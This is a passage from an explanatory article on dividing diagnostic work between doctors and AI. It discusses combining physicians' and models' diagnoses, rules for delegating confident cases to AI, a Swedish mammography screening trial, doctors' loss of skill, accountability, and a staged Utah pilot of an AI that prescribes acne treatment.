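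These gains may be smaller in hospitals. The platform's editors chose cases partly for their educational value, which probably left out many very easy and very difficult ones, and Zöller and colleagues regard the improvement as an upper bound. The models also date from 2023 and 2024, and the best of them gained least from a doctor's list, so a much stronger model would probably gain even less.

A language model can also combine doctors' diagnoses with its own. In *Physician input improves generative artificial intelligence models' diagnostic performance in solving complex clinical cases*, Lam, Calvo Latorre and colleagues (2025) gave five models 35 difficult cases from Massachusetts General Hospital, then added lists of diagnoses written by resident physicians. With the pooled lists of several residents, the models ranked the right diagnosis first more often, and included it more often, than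 they had alone. A single resident's list sometimes improved a model's answer and sometimes made it worse.

That difference is consistent with the experiments by Lopez and colleagues, in which a clinician's list that omitted the right diagnosis led models away from it. Several doctors are less likely to all miss a disease than one doctor is to miss it. But with only 35 cases, each case changes the result by almost 3 percentage points, so the study gives only a rough estimate of how much pooling helps.

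The radiology experiment also suggests that the gain over a good machine may be modest. Even an ideal combination of the machine's and a radiologist's probabilities was only slightly better than the machine alone.

### Letting the machine take some cases

Under delegation, AI handles certain routine cases on its own, such as normal chest X-rays, whereas a combination rule still needs a doctor to examine every case. The medical researchers Rajpurkar and Topol include delegation among three ways of dividing the work, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *How typos can change your AI medical diagnosis*.

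Rajpurkar is also one of the researchers who ran the radiology experiment, and Agarwal and colleagues used its data to work out which cases to delegate. Their rule starts from the machine's probability for a finding, which they assume costs nothing to obtain. It then chooses among the machine alone, an unaided radiologist and a radiologist who sees the probability. For each option, the expected cost is:

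(chance of a miss × cost of a miss) + (chance of a false alarm × cost of a false alarm) + cost of the doctor's time

The rule picks the option with the lowest total penalty. Suppose the penalty is 100 units for a missed finding, 50 for a false alarm and 3 for a radiologist's time, and the machine's probabilities are accurate.

- **The machine gives 2%.** If it clears all such patients, it misses 2 in 100, for an average cost of 2 units. A radiologist would cost 3 units even if they never made a mistake, so the machine should decide.
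- **The machine gives 40%.** If it flags all such patients, 60 in 100 are false alarms, for an average cost of 30 units. A radiologist who is right about 80% of patients with the finding and 80% of those without it costs 14 units in errors and 3 in time. The radiologist should decide.
- **The machine gives 95%.** If it flags all such patients, 5 in 100 are false alarms, for an average cost of 2.5 units. Again the machine should decide.

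Nobody knows how heavily to count a missed finding, so the researchers repeated the calculation for a range of values. They found that the rule should send most cases to the radiologist alone or the machine alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the machine's output.

The earlier results explain why. When the machine was confident, it could usually decide alone and save the radiologist's time. When it was uncertain, a radiologist helped most, but seeing the machine's output made the radiologist's decisions worse. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, the rule would send many more patients to the team. The rule therefore depends on the mistakes radiologists make now, and better training could change it.

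This calculation is not a clinical trial. The rule also assigns each finding separately, whereas a radiologist reads a whole X-ray. If the machine checks the heart and the radiologist checks the lungs, the patient still needs a radiologist, so the hospital saves less time than the calculation suggests. A radiologist might also notice something that nobody trained the machine to find.

A hospital that wants to use such a rule elsewhere may not need a detailed model of its doctors' mistakes. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, show that it can be enough to measure how often people decide correctly after seeing each level of the machine's confidence. This measurement is a *sufficient statistic*, meaning that it contains everything needed to choose the best policy. It already reflects any tendency to mistrust the machine or to stop making an effort when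 its confidence is high.

For example, if a machine's confidence scores are well calibrated, the predictions it makes with 95% confidence will be right 95% of the time. The machine should decide those cases if people who see its predictions are right 92% of the time. But if its confidence is 60% and people are right 75% of the time in such cases, people should decide.

The researchers tested this approach on people checking facts online. Under the best policy, the machine decided the cases where it was confident, and people decided the uncertain ones with its prediction in view. Most of the benefit came from automation, and showing people the prediction added almost nothing. Fact-checking is far from medicine, but the radiology calculation also favored automating the cases where the machine was confident. In radiology, however, showing the uncertain predictions harmed the radiologists' performance.

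### Sorting mammograms in Sweden

The best clinical evidence for changing the division of work comes from a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. It tested a cautious variant of delegation in which at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. The AI estimated the risk of cancer, and one radiologist read the lower-risk mammograms while two read the highest-risk ones. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

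*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports that screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, with no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. Interim results had shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload, according to ecancer.

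These percentages can make the benefit look larger than the trial has established, because each group's total includes only cancers found at screening or before the next one. If the control group had 100 cancers, with about 74 found at screening and 26 afterwards, the published figures imply that a group of the same size screened with AI would have about 95 found at screening and 23 afterwards. That is about 21 more cancers found at screening, but only about 3 fewer found before the next one.

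Some of the other 18 may be slow-growing cancers that would have surfaced later, when they were harder to treat. Others might never have caused harm. Researchers would need to follow the women for longer to tell how many benefited from the earlier diagnosis.

Even so, this is a much better result than the older detection software achieved in American clinics. The AI both sorted the mammograms and marked them, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed to the improvement. It also had no machine-alone group, so it cannot test for synergy.

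### Who should have the last word

Physicians in the dermatology study introduced about twice as many errors by overruling the AI as they corrected. This weakens the usual argument for giving doctors the final decision, which is that they will catch the machine's mistakes. Letting the machine decide the cases where its confidence is highest could avoid some of these new errors and would free doctors for the patients who need them more.

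Responsibility is a separate reason to keep a doctor in charge. Berger and colleagues argue that a human expert, unlike an algorithm, can be held legally and ethically accountable, and they note that the European AI Act calls for human oversight of high-stakes uses. Similarly, Agarwal and colleagues observe that the AI tools the US Food and Drug Administration has approved for clinical decisions typically support a clinician rather than work alone.

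These rules ensure that somebody answers for a decision, but they are not evidence that the decision is better. Lawmakers could instead make the hospital or the manufacturer answerable when a machine decides alone. If they do require a doctor, the tie-breaking rule would serve much of the purpose. Under that rule, a person has reached every final answer without seeing the machine's, so a doctor can explain and defend it. A doctor who only signs off the machine's decisions is liable for them without having made a judgement.

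Rare but serious machine errors are a stronger objection to automation, because designs that rely more on the machine also let more of its errors through. In simulations by Berger's team, the tie-breaking rule was about 10 points more accurate than people advised by the machine when the machine was right, and about 12 points less accurate when it was wrong. The rule was more accurate overall because the machine was right 77% of the time. If the machine's rare errors were much more dangerous than the doctors' ordinary ones, average accuracy would be a poor basis for choosing a design.

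Having a doctor involved only partly protects against such errors, because doctors sometimes accept the machine's wrong answers. Doctors who have already formed an opinion are better able to notice a mistake, which is a reason to ask for their answer before showing them the machine's.

Doctors may also lose the skills they would need to catch the machine's errors. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish endoscopists before and after their centres began using AI to find growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which the doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

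How much skill people lose may depend on how they use the machine. Berger and colleagues cite early studies in education, some finding that students learned less when they used AI as a crutch and others finding benefits when people first tried to solve the problem themselves. Designs that require an independent answer from the doctor therefore have an advantage that a single accuracy score does not measure. Delegating some cases to the machine keeps doctors practising on the rest, but could leave trainees with few of the routine cases from which they learn what normal looks like.

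One way to manage these risks is to begin with close supervision and loosen it as evidence accumulates. Utah is trying this with an AI from Nolla Health that issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the AI's decisions after they are made, and from then on checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

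This narrow task is a sensible place to start, because a poor choice of acne cream will seldom do lasting harm. Reviewing the first 500 patients should reveal common faults but would probably miss rare ones. An error that affects one patient in 1,000 has only about a 39% chance of occurring even once among 500 patients, and a physician would still have to recognise it. To be 95% confident that such errors affect fewer than one patient in 1,000, reviewers would have to check about 3,000 patients without finding any. A state extending the scheme to drugs for which a rare prescribing error can kill would need a much longer period of full review.
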